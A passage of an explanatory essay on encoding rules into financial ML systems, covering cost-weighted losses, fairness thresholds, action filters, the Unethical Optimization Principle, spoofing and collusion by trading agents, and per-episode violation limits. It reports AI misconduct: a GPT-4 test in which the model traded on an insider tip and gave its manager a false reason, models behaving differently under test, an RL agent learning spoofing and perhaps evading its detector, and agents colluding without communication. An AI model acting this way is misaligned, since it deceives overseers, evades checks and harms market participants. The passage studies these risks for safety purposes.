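The hospital should therefore flag any patient whose probability of pneumonia exceeds 1%. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule: estimate the probabilities, then pick the answer with the lowest expected cost. If the doctor decides that a missed case is only 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the hospital can raise the threshold to 2% without retraining the model.

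The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in a hundred of the images rated at 1% really shows pneumonia. Standard training aims at this. Its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and on average this is lowest when the model reports the true probability. With the 99-to-1 weights, the output that minimises the loss is instead

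99q / (99q + 1 − q)

This turns a true probability of 1% into 50%, 10% into 92%, and 50% into 99%. The weights distort the probabilities much as the penalty distorted the forecast for C. But with a cutoff at 50%, the weighted model should flag the same patients as the unweighted model with a cutoff at 1%. In theory, then, it doesn't matter whether the engineers apply the weights in training or at the point of decision.

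In practice it does, as the economists Autor, Caplin and colleagues found in *Misaligned by Design* (2025). They trained a deep network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or with no finding, giving extra weight to one disease, and then repeated this with a different disease weighted. They also trained a second type of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, with the extra weight on the hardest category in each. The ratio of the weights was always 99 to 1. In each case they compared weighted training with unweighted training followed by the many-category version of the formula above. The table gives averages over five runs on images kept out of training. Lower losses and higher scores are better, and the score counts correct answers using the same weights.

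| Category with the extra weight | Weighted loss, weights in training | Weighted loss, weights applied afterwards | Score, weights in training | Score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
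| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

The networks trained without the weights did better on the weighted loss than the networks trained to minimise it. For every category except infiltration, the worst of the five unweighted runs beat the best weighted run. The weights were still necessary, because unadjusted predictions from the unweighted networks did worse than weighted training for pneumonia.

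### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the network's task into learning to tell the images apart and choosing an answer based on what it has learned. The weights give it the right incentive for choosing but can weaken its incentive to learn.

Suppose that, as far as the network can tell, each patient in a group has a 50% chance of pneumonia, but it could learn to split them into two equal groups with chances of 90% and 10%. Under the ordinary loss, learning this would lower the average loss for these patients by 0.37. With weights of 1.98 for pneumonia and 0.02 for no pneumonia, which have the same 99-to-1 ratio and average one, it would lower the loss by only 0.017. The weighted network gains little from telling these patients apart because it reports a probability above 90% for all of them either way. Multiplying both weights by a large number would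 not help, because engineers would have to reduce the learning rate to match.

A doctor with a 1% threshold would flag both a 10% case and a 90% case, so telling them apart doesn't directly change the hospital's decision. But networks learn gradually, and whatever separates those cases on an X-ray probably also helps to separate a 0.5% case from a 2% one, which does affect the decision. Autor and colleagues' theory doesn't prove that this learning carries over. They note that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so weighting might even help where the early learning is very easy.

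The practical gains are also smaller than the losses would lead one to expect. For an enlarged heart and for infiltration, the scores for correct answers were the same to three decimal places. Earlier work by three of the four researchers, on a two-category version, found an effect too small to matter much. The researchers kept standard training settings throughout, so weighted training might have done better with settings chosen for it. The study is good evidence that putting values into the loss can backfire, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

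The finding applies most directly to the fund's recogniser for forced labour. If investing in an abusive company is 19 times as bad as wrongly excluding a clean one, the fund can train the recogniser on plain labels and exclude every company it rates as more than 5% likely to be abusive.

### Separate thresholds for separate groups

Earlier research on fairness reached a similar conclusion. A bank can close a gap between groups after training by giving each group its own threshold. In the earlier example of ten qualified applicants, the bank approved four of the five in group X and three of the five in group Y. If it lowers the threshold for Y from 0 to −1.5, it also approves the applicant who scored −1. This closes the gap of 20 percentage points without changing anyone's score.

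*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) proves that if the model's probabilities are correct, setting a separate threshold for each group gives the highest possible accuracy for any permitted gap in approval rates. The paper compares such thresholds with methods that use group membership during training but withhold it from the finished model. A model trained that way can close the gap only by using other inputs that happen to differ between the groups.

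Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up hiring record in which employers had hired on work experience alone. Men had more experience on average, and women had longer hair. A method that applied the constraint during training brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by favouring long hair. It rejected several women with more than twelve years' experience because their hair was short, and it helped some long-haired men. The same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme, which the researchers had altered to simulate past discrimination against women. The training constraint changed 43 admissions to rejections, including those of five women. Setting a separate threshold for each group would have given priority to the best-qualified people in each. Lipton and colleagues also object that training constraints "distort the predicted probabilities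 themselves", leaving it unclear what the model's output means.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, compared simple thresholds with more sophisticated training methods, which many researchers still assumed would do better. They tested 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from American census surveys. For each task, they took the most accurate model, regardless of fairness, and gave it group thresholds. At every permitted gap in error rates, this model matched or beat all the others. Cruz and Hardt think earlier comparisons were unfair to thresholds because researchers usually required thresholds to close the gap completely while allowing rival methods to leave some of it open, and the rival methods often started from better models.

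To remove the second problem, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and reset its thresholds for accuracy alone, which showed how accurate its underlying scores were. They call this step unprocessing. On three of the five main census tasks, the most accurate scores came from a model built with a fairness method, so these methods helped by producing better predictions, to which the bank could then apply thresholds. The study covers only tabular data, and theorists have constructed cases in which thresholds are not the best solution.

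Group-specific thresholds have a legal drawback, because the decision-maker must know each person's group and treat the groups differently. In American hiring, *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), a section of the U.S. Code, forbids employers to use "different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added that rule in 1991, and it may well cover a hiring model's score. Lipton and colleagues argue that using group membership only in training may not avoid the problem, because if the other inputs reveal the group, a powerful enough model can reconstruct it and apply separate standards anyway. They consider this no less legally suspect.

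The American consumer finance regulator has stopped using statistical gaps between groups as evidence of discrimination under the main fair-lending statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). American banks now have less legal reason to close such gaps by any method, though the law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that courts may not accept the regulator's reading. In Europe, the EU AI Act's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction* now lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, but only exceptionally and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. That permission doesn't obviously extend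 to a bank looking up each applicant's ethnicity before deciding on a loan.

The fund doesn't have this difficulty. When it makes a purchase, it needs to know whether the company is on a sanctions list, and it is legally expected to check.

### Ruling an action out

A threshold changes which answer the system gives, but a filter removes some actions altogether. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, proposed a framework that combines such a filter with training. They wrote a short program that receives a set of possible actions, each described by yes-or-no entries, such as whether it involves a deliberate lie or discriminates against someone. A designer can mark a rule as hard. The program then rejects any action that breaks a hard rule whenever another available action breaks none. In their example, an action that discriminates in order to avoid a minor inconvenience loses to one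 that causes the inconvenience. (The program compares violations of all other rules by a ranking of priorities.)

If the fund marks the sanctions clause as hard, the program buys A rather than C, whether C is expected to return 6% or 600%. With a fixed penalty, the program would buy C once its expected return was high enough.

If every available action breaks a hard rule, the framework reports that no action is admissible. A fund that only buys shares can always avoid this if its designers include "buy nothing" among the options. But the American ban on Chinese military-industrial companies covers sales as well as purchases, so a fund that owned such shares when the ban began, and whose own rules forbade it to keep them, could find that every option broke some rule. The code that Drechsler and Plump print would still rank the options by the other rules they break. Someone must therefore decide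 in advance whether the system may carry out the least bad option or must stop and ask a person. The program also reports a tie when two actions break the same number of rules at every level of priority, so that a person can choose.

Drechsler and Plump give worked examples, not tests on a trained model. They stress that the program reasons only about the entries it receives. If an earlier step records a manipulative message as honest, the program will approve the message even though its reasoning is formally correct.

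### What a filter misses

People often cite that last weakness as a reason to enforce clauses in training. If the fund's list omits a subsidiary of C, a filter will let the subsidiary through. A network trained on many examples of barred companies might learn what they have in common and avoid the subsidiary too. But a penalty computed from the same faulty list would also miss the subsidiary, and training would then shift money towards it. Training a forecaster only on returns does not reward it for favouring companies that the filter misses.

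Violations that build up over time are a stronger reason for applying the clause in training. Suppose the fund signs a contract to deliver, three months later, a basket of shares that includes C. A filter that checks each order against the list of barred purchases would not block the contract. On the delivery date, the fund must either buy C illegally or break the contract. A system trained on whole sequences of trades, with a penalty for how they end, can learn not to sign. Filters that keep a record can also handle some sequences, but somebody has to foresee each pattern and write a rule for it. Drechsler and Plump, for example, describe rules that require authorisation before a dangerous action, or a response within a set number of steps after an emergency.

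Substitutes are another problem. A bank might offer the fund a swap, a contract that pays whatever C's shares return in exchange for a fee. If the forecast for C is 6%, an accurate forecast for the swap might be 5.8% after the fee. Once the filter removes B and C, the decision rule divides the money between A, at 4%, and the swap. It puts $7.1 million into the swap, leaving the fund more exposed to C than when it held $6 million of the shares.

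A better measure would be the fund's exposure, meaning how much it gains or loses when C's share price moves. The swap earns about $71,000 if the price rises by 1%, and a filter could block it on that basis. Exposure can also come from dozens of index funds that each own a little of C. A filter that checks one order at a time would allow them all. A filter that checks the whole portfolio could reject the portfolio but would not show which holdings to change, whereas the gradient of a penalty on exposure shows which direction to adjust every holding.

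Filters can also damage a sensible plan by removing part of it. If a network buys C and bets against C's main competitor to reduce risk, a filter that blocks only the purchase leaves the fund with an unhedged bet against the competitor.

### Choosing between them, or using both

A filter suits a clause that allows no exceptions and can be checked at the moment of action, especially if the rule changes faster than the fund can retrain its model. The sanctions clause is one example. Judgments about which mistakes are worse, and by how much, should also be applied after training, as a threshold on undistorted probabilities, at least where the law lets the decision-maker use the necessary facts. If other people rely on the model's predictions, that is another reason not to alter those predictions. Clauses about a whole portfolio or a long course of dealing need a penalty or a limit in training,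 because there may be no good option left by the time a filter checks the final order.

The fund could divide the work between two networks and a filter. The first network would forecast returns, with no ethical term in its loss. The second would turn the forecasts into holdings. Designers would remove the second network's outputs for B and C before the softmax layer, so that it learned from the start to build portfolios without them. They would also train it under a limit on exposure to C. The filter would check the final orders against that morning's sanctions list.

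If the filter blocks many orders, the network that chooses holdings is planning badly. Drechsler and Plump want to feed such results back into training, and they warn against treating formal rules as just a final check. But a network trained on the filter's results also learns which violations the filter fails to block. The fund would therefore need another check, such as a periodic review by people, whose results it never uses for training.

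## How profit-seeking trading systems treat the rules they are given

Even a careful designer will miss some violations. A sanctions list may omit a subsidiary, and a system for detecting forced labour will fail to flag some abusive companies. If breaking the rule is profitable, a fund that searches for profit will invest in these companies more often than one that chooses its portfolios at random.

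### The Unethical Optimization Principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2019), in *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, worked out how much more often. They imagine a system that picks one strategy from a large set. Each strategy has an apparent return, adjusted for risk, which the system estimates from its data and tries to maximise. Some strategies also have a hidden cost, because customers, courts or regulators may later punish the company for using them. Leaving aside errors of estimation,

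true return = apparent return − hidden cost

Beale and colleagues call a strategy unethical if its expected hidden cost is above zero. By that definition, a wrong that nobody would punish counts as ethical, so the principle is about risks to the system's owner. Those risks can be large, and the paper cites $276 billion in penalties for misconduct by Western banks.

Let η be the share of available strategies that are unethical, and p the probability that the system picks one of them. The unethical odds ratio compares the system with a random choice:

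odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)]

Suppose the ratio is 10 and 5% of the strategies are unethical. The odds of picking one at random are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The search multiplies those odds by 10, to 0.53, a probability of 0.53 / 1.53, or about 35%. If only 1% of the strategies are unethical, the odds rise from 0.0101 to 0.101, and the probability is about 9%. If the ratio stayed the same, a fund that found and removed four fifths of its unethical strategies would cut its risk of picking one from 35% to about 9%, which is still about nine times the share of unethical strategies left in the set.

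The ratio exceeds 1 because hidden costs make unethical strategies look better than they are. If both kinds of strategy have the same average true return, the average apparent return of the unethical ones is higher by the average hidden cost. Hidden costs also vary between strategies, which spreads out the apparent returns. Beale and colleagues write Δ for the increase in the average and γ for the extra spread, so γ = 0.2 means a standard deviation 20% larger.

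### Why the tails matter

The system keeps only the best strategy it finds, so the chance that it picks an unethical one depends on how many ethical and unethical strategies have the highest apparent returns. Suppose 10% of strategies are unethical, apparent returns in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the average is 0.5 higher for the unethical group.

| Apparent return above | Ethical strategies, per billion | Unethical strategies, per billion | Unethical share of all strategies above this level |
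|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 million | 67 million | 25% |
| 4 | 32,000 | 233,000 | 45% |
| 6 | 1 | 19 | 68% |

An unethical strategy is about three times as likely as an ethical one to return more than 2, and 19 times as likely to return more than 6. The bell curve falls proportionally faster at higher returns, so the same advantage in average return makes a bigger difference there. Searching more strategies usually raises the best return found, and as the number of strategies grows, the probability that the best one is unethical approaches 100%.

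Fat-tailed returns, where extreme results are much more common, behave differently. In a Pareto distribution, the share of strategies that return more than x is x^(−ν), and a smaller ν means a fatter tail. With ν = 3, the same head start of 0.5 makes an unethical strategy 2.4 times as likely to exceed 2, but only 1.1 times as likely to exceed 20. Extra spread, γ, multiplies the odds of picking an unethical strategy by (1 + γ)^ν at every level of return. With γ = 0.2 and ν = 3, the multiplier is 1.73, so if 10% of strategies are unethical, the chance of picking one is 16%, however large the search. Fat tails do not make a search safe, though, because the multiplier rises to about 17 with γ = 0.5 and ν = 7.

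Beale and colleagues also simulated searches through 10,000 strategies, 10% of them unethical. The table shows how often the best strategy was unethical. The fatter-tailed returns follow a Student t distribution with 12 degrees of freedom, which is only moderately fat-tailed.

| Advantage of unethical strategies | Bell curve | Fatter tail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 9.8% |
| Higher average (Δ = 0.5) | 41.4% | 20.4% |
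| Greater spread (γ = 0.2) | 54.0% | 33.7% |
| Both | 86.8% | 50.1% |

A fund should not rely on the fat tails of daily share returns for protection, because the relevant distribution is that of apparent returns across strategies. A strategy's apparent return is usually an average over many trades, and averaging brings a distribution closer to a bell curve. Beale and colleagues advise owners and regulators to sample the strategies and look at the distribution. They also suggest inspecting the strategies with the highest apparent returns, since the system is most likely to choose from these. Simply counting the unethical strategies among them will understate the danger. In the simulation with a bell curve and both advantages, 38.6% of the top 200 strategies were unethical, but the single best was unethical in 86.8% of runs.

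### Independent strategies and a head start

The calculation treats 10,000 strategies as 10,000 independent chances of a high return, but a fund's portfolios are not independent. Moving one dollar from A to C creates a new portfolio with almost the same return, so the millions of portfolios the fund could build from three companies amount to only a few independent chances.

Beale and colleagues propose estimating the effective number of strategies by finding how far apart two strategies must be before a very high return on one stops predicting a very high return on the other. In their example, the strategies lay along a line 1,000 units long and that distance was one or two units, so the line held roughly 500 to 1,000 independent strategies, however finely a system searched it. If returns follow a bell curve, a smaller effective number means a lower odds ratio.

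The head start is also an assumption. It follows if ethical and unethical strategies have equal true returns, but nothing guarantees that they do. A company that uses forced labour may also be badly run. If the unethical strategies in the first table had an average 0.5 lower than the others, instead of 0.5 higher, they would make up only about 1% of the strategies returning more than 4. Searching for profit would then protect the fund. (If their returns were also more spread out, that would eventually outweigh the lower average, but only in a large enough search.)

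The assumption is most plausible for rules that forbid something because it is profitable, such as trading on inside information. It is less plausible for the sanctions clause, because governments sanction companies for political reasons, and a sanctioned company's shares may do better or worse than others afterwards.

### Does a forecaster escape?

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) distinguish two kinds of failure. A failure is strategic if the learner changes the world during training to raise its reward, and agnostic if the harm appears only later, as a side effect of using the trained system. They argue that most learning algorithms then in use could not fail strategically, which is the kind of failure people fear most.

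Their example of a strategic failure is a fleet of self-driving cars that keeps learning on the road. The reward covers accidents, speed and smoothness, but the designers forgot to include carrying passengers. One day all the cars stop, and when the confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away at the legal speed. Their suggested example of an agnostic failure is binge-watching, which emerged after Netflix improved its recommendations.

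They prove that supervised learning is never strategic. Training draws its examples from a fixed source, so changing the model changes its answers but not the examples. No forecast the fund's network makes during training can alter last year's share prices. The state of the world would therefore be the same whichever model the training produced.

The proof works because this imaginary checker sees the facts and the labels but not the model's answers. In the fund's case, it would see share prices but not purchases, so it would approve a network that put all $12 million into the sanctioned company. The proof therefore rules out manipulation during training but not illegal holdings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues class any later harm as a side effect or as misuse, and they accept that it could be catastrophic.

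They also point out that a designer could, in theory, fix almost any reward by subtracting a huge penalty whenever the outcome is unacceptable. The hard part, they say, is writing a program that can recognise such an outcome.

The Unethical Optimization Principle applies wherever a system selects for profit. With a forecasting model, that selection happens after training, when a decision rule uses the forecasts to allocate money. Fitting past returns does not by itself favour barred companies, but the decision rule may. Suppose 5% of companies are barred, and their forecast returns average 6%, compared with 4% for the rest. A rule that divides the money in proportion to the forecasts puts 7.3% of it in barred companies, an odds ratio of only 1.5. A rule that puts all the money into the company with the highest forecast maximises forecast profit, and its odds ratio could be much higher.

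A team can also search for a profitable strategy itself, by training 500 forecasting models, testing them on past data and keeping the one that would have earned the most, even though each model was trained only to fit labels.

Until recently, most machine learning in trading was supervised learning. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, summarises a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM of proprietary traders, which are firms that trade with their own money. Machine learning was common among them, but it was mainly supervised learning with simple regression models, which used features such as recent trends and the balance of buy and sell orders. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in future. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a June speech by a deputy governor of the Bank, reports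 that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

### An agent that discovered spoofing

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested whether a trading agent rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing, the practice of placing orders that one means to cancel. The agent learned by trial and error and could both place and cancel orders.

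The experiments took place in a simulated stock market with about a thousand other traders. Most traded on private estimates of what the share was worth. Ten imitated high-frequency traders, who predict the next price movement from the order book, the list of unfilled orders. Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares and then placed large bids slightly below the highest existing bid. The high-frequency traders treated these bids as real demand and pushed the price up. The program then sold its shares and cancelled the bids.

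Byrd used this program to train a recogniser. He cut the records of all the traders into 2,611,707 sequences of twenty actions, of which 84,666 came from the spoofer. The final recogniser used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On about 520,000 sequences kept out of training, it missed one case of spoofing and flagged 36 innocent sequences. These results are excellent, but all the examples of spoofing came from one program, so the recogniser could learn only how that program spoofs.

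Byrd next trained a learning agent that could only buy, sell or do nothing. It made a modest profit and could not spoof, because it had no way to cancel an order. A second agent could also place bids below the market price and cancel them. Nobody steered it towards spoofing, but it learned to spoof and made about 150 times as much money as the first. Byrd then trained two more agents with the same options as the second, each with a correction based on the recogniser's score.

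| Trader | Average daily profit | Average recogniser score | Average daily loss of each high-frequency trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program | $517 | 0.000 | $1,654 |
| Spoofing program | $48,627 | 0.842 | $158,853 |
| Learner that could not cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | $1,776 |
| Unrestricted learner | $61,764 | 0.755 | $756,587 |
| Learner with corrected rewards | $19,987 | 0.072 | $86,130 |
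| Learner with corrected choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | $83,964 |

(The two programs in the table follow fixed rules that Byrd wrote for comparison with the learners. The last column leaves out the fastest of the ten high-frequency traders.)

### Two corrections

The correction to rewards shrinks the profit from a sale according to the recogniser's score, Θ, for the agent's last twenty actions:

corrected reward = profit × (1 − Θ)

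A profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as $100. The reduction grows with the profit, so unlike a penalty with a fixed weight, it does not become relatively weaker as profits rise. But the corrected reward never falls below zero. A spoofing profit of $100,000 with a score of 0.99 still counts as $1,000, more than double what the learner that could not cancel orders made in an average day. The correction removes the incentive completely only if the score is exactly 1.

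The other correction changes how the agent chooses. For each possible action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q of the long-run profit, and it normally picks actions with probabilities proportional to e^Q. Byrd's version adds each candidate action to the agent's recent history, asks the recogniser to score the result, and uses

probability of a = e^(Qₐ(1 − Θₐ)) / sum of e^(Qⱼ(1 − Θⱼ)) over all actions j

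Suppose one action has an estimate of 3 and would bring the recogniser's score to 0.9, while a second has an estimate of 1 and a score of 0. Without the correction, the agent picks the first, suspicious action 88% of the time. With it, that action's exponent falls from 3 to 0.3, and its probability drops to 33%. The formula is flawed for negative estimates. An estimate of −2 with a score of 0.9 becomes −0.2, so an action that looks like spoofing and is expected to lose money becomes more likely. That may have mattered little in this market, where spoofing was very profitable.

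The corrected agents earned about two thirds less than the unrestricted learner did with orders of 2,500 shares, which is the comparison Byrd uses. With orders of 1,500 shares, the unrestricted learner made $120,997 a day, and the corrected agents earned more than four fifths less than that.

Byrd concludes that the corrected agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof. The last column of the table gives some reason to doubt this. The corrected agents cost each high-frequency trader about fifty times as much as the honest program did, and about half as much as the spoofing program. They may have found a legitimate strategy that happens to hurt the same traders, or they may have learned to mislead those traders in ways the recogniser does not detect, as LaCroix and Bengio would expect of a system that works at the edge of its rules. Byrd acknowledges that he is equating spoofing with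 a high score and that the method can only discourage what the recogniser detects. He recommends using several recognisers together.

The learner that could not cancel orders avoided the problem completely but made almost none of the profit. If a fund has no legitimate need to cancel orders quickly, removing that action is safer than correcting the reward for it.

### Collusion without communication

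A single trader can break the law by spoofing, but competition law is largely about what traders do together. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* whether trading agents could achieve the results of a cartel without any agreement.

Funds can make more money by forming a cartel than by competing. Suppose two funds both know a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every thousand shares they buy between them raises the price by $1, so each fund's purchases reduce the other's profit.

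| | Shares bought by each fund | Rise in price | Profit per share | Profit of each fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The funds compete | 4,000 | $8 | $4 | $16,000 |
| The funds form a cartel | 3,000 | $6 | $6 | $18,000 |
| One fund cheats on the cartel | 4,500 and 3,000 | $7.50 | $4.50 | $20,250 and $13,500 |

Both funds earn more if both hold back, but each is tempted to cheat. A cartel therefore usually needs some way to detect cheating and punish it, and competition authorities look for the communication that this seems to require.

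In the simulated market, two agents traded against each other over and over, alongside investors who paid no attention to news and others who traded at random. Each agent kept a table with an estimated long-run profit for every order size in every situation. After each round it updated one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The agents usually picked the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tried one at random, though less often over time. Each saw the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. They could not send each other messages, and each agent's reward was its own profit.

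When there was little random trading, the agents ended up about three quarters of the way from the competitive profit to the cartel profit, earning roughly 10% more than they would have by competing. (In the example above, three quarters of the way is $17,500, or 9% more.) They had learned to use the price to discourage each other from trading aggressively. They kept holding back as long as the last price had moved only moderately. After a larger move, which aggressive trading by one of them would cause, they all traded aggressively for a while, reducing everyone's profits.

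When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy for this, but the agents still earned more than competing traders would, because of a bias in how they learned. A large order could lose a lot of money if random traders happened to push the price the wrong way. After such a loss, the agent lowered its estimate of the profit from large orders and stopped placing them, so the estimate stayed too low. After a lucky gain, the agent repeated the order and soon corrected its estimate. As a result, all the agents traded too cautiously, which kept prices favourable and benefited them all. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and this one "artificial stupidity".

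The agents took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, so they could hardly have learned this from scratch in a live market. But firms often train such systems in simulated markets before letting them trade with real money.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank conference, describes a follow-up study, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, in which the agents could plan ahead. When an asset's value rose, the agents bought together until the price overshot that value, then sold to investors who follow trends. The study's abstract reports that they coordinated these bubbles "without communication or shared intent".

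A rule against agreements does not cover this behaviour, because there is no agreement. Training would have the same gap if a designer measured breaches of competition law by counting messages to rivals. The count would be zero for all of these agents, so no penalty weight or limit would change what they learned.

A regulator could instead check whether traders earn more than they would under competition. Dou and colleagues can do this because they built the market and can calculate the competitive profit. Nobody knows that figure for a real market, and a trader may hold back out of ordinary caution. It may be easier to look at where the systems come from. In an earlier version of the paper, Dou and colleagues compare firms that use similar underlying models to a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier. In their simulations, similar algorithms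 made collusion easier but were not essential to it.

The columnist Aaron Brown (2025) rejects the whole description in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. This is a fair objection to blaming the agents, or perhaps their owners, but it doesn't affect the finding about harm. Under both mechanisms, more collusion made prices less informative about the asset's value and the market less liquid, meaning that trades moved the price more.

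### Language models as traders

The agents in these experiments start with no knowledge of law, whereas a language model has learned from its training text that insider trading is illegal. In 2023, the research organisation Apollo Research tested whether this knowledge was enough to stop a model from doing it. It put GPT-4, then a leading model, in charge of a simulated portfolio, placed it under pressure to perform and gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. The model often traded on the tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. The result shows that a model can know a rule and still break it, but it does not show how a current model would behave, because GPT-4 is now long out of date.

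Tests of this kind have become harder to interpret. Breeden refers to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Goldstein argues that experiments on trading agents should carry over to real markets because the agents, unlike human subjects, do not know that they are in a laboratory. That assumption holds for an agent that consists of a table of profit estimates, although the simulated market may still be unrealistic. But a language model may recognise a familiar kind of test and behave well only while it lasts.

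### What supervisors propose

Hall discusses an imaginary trading network called Flo, which makes money by predicting other traders' orders. Flo might learn that turmoil is profitable and start to amplify shocks, for example by selling into a falling market, though nobody would notice on ordinary days.

To prevent this, Hall suggests regulators or trading venues could require such a system to learn their rule book as a "constitution". The idea comes from a 2022 paper by the AI company Anthropic, in which a language model assessed its own answers against written principles and learned from the results. Hall is cautious about making this compulsory, since managers are already responsible for keeping their algorithms within the rules. He expects each firm to adapt the rules to its own models, update the training whenever a model departs from what the regulator intended, and repeat the training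 so that the model does not forget.

The method needs a model that can process written language. A network that takes in only prices and orders cannot apply a paragraph about market abuse, so somebody would first have to turn the paragraph into a classifier or a formula. A language model could apply the text directly, but it would still have to decide borderline cases that the written rule doesn't settle.

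Hall also wants firms to test whether a system values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". A fund that sets its penalty weight to the expected fine would train its system to fail that test, because the expected fine, and so the weight, falls when detection becomes less likely.

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of building public policy aims into the objectives of trading agents. She also asked whether markets need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. The Bank is studying these questions with the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements by simulating how agents come to herd, or all trade the same way at once. In April it told MPs that its tests would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing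 AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

These ideas are still under study and are not draft rules. Even so, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Phoebe Seers of Reuters saw a possible change of direction, noting that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient. Breeden now says that those rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person cannot realistically approve every action an agent takes.

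A public policy aim such as market stability would be difficult to write as a penalty. If regulators wanted each fund's loss function to include a penalty for making markets less stable, it would have to depend on how much of the instability the fund's own orders caused. A supervised system trained on past prices cannot learn this, because those prices do not respond to its orders. Even in a realistic simulator, one fund's effect may be tiny, while a thousand similar funds selling together could cause a crash. A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading when prices fall too far, whatever the cause, so it does not need these estimates. However, it acts only after much of the damage has happened.

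### Rules that depend on intent

Under American law, a trader commits spoofing by placing an order to buy or sell that she already intends to cancel before anyone can trade on it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces the law, says that reckless trading does not count as spoofing. Byrd infers that an agent that discovers spoofing by accident may not be breaking current law. It is hard to say what intent would mean for his agent. Its table contains a high number for placing bids in certain conditions because, in training, profits followed those bids and their later cancellation.

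One response is to look for fault in the people who run the system. Hall says that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for the difference if it causes a problem. This works well for a general duty to control one's algorithms, but less well for an offence that requires intent, because the manager may not have known what the agent had learned. A firm can claim ignorance if it never runs a recogniser on its agent, but not once it has seen a score of 0.755, so the law would give firms a reason not to check. Byrd recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use recognisers, and a requirement would remove that reason.

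Regulators could also stop relying on intent when the trader is a machine. Goldstein argues that the traditional approach to collusion and manipulation, which looks for communication or intent, may need to change for algorithms. A spoofing rule that doesn't require intent would need another way to protect traders who cancel large orders for good reasons. To help identify spoofing, a regulator could run the agent in a simulator, once among traders who react to the order book and once among traders who ignore it. If the agent's profit disappears in the second run, it probably came from misleading other traders.

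## Averages, rare violations and testing the trained system

Most of the penalties and limits described so far act on an average, but a ban applies to every trade. A fund that makes a million trades a year and limits illegal trades to an average of 1 in 10,000 can make 100 illegal trades a year without exceeding its limit.

An average also hides how the violations are distributed. Suppose two systems each make 100 trades a day for 100 days, and 1% of each system's trades are illegal. The first makes one illegal trade every day, while the second makes all 100 of its illegal trades on a single day. A penalty on the average rate would be the same for both, but a regulator who counts the days on which a firm broke the law would prefer the second system, and an owner who could go bankrupt after one disastrous day would prefer the first.

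### Counting violations episode by episode

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning. Each of their agents played Craftax, a survival game, under one of three rules: not to kill harmless animals, not to cut more than eight units of wood, or not to attack hostile creatures from a distance. An episode was one play of the game.

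They compared four ways of training. One subtracted ten points for each violation, and some versions also ended the episode after one or more violations. Another tried five fixed weights on the penalty. Another used a Lagrange multiplier to hold the average number of violations to a limit. The last scored each episode separately, before any averaging:

episode score = game score × gate − number of violations

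The gate is close to 1 while the episode stays within its allowance and close to 0 once it exceeds it. With an allowance of one kill, an episode with a game score of 34 counts as 34 with no kills, about 33 with one and about −2 with two. An episode with no kills cannot offset the second kill in another episode.

An agent trained without any rule scored 37.1 and killed a harmless animal in 95% of episodes. The table compares three agents that were allowed some killing, each tested on about 2,400 episodes.

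| Training method | Average game score | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Limit on the average | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
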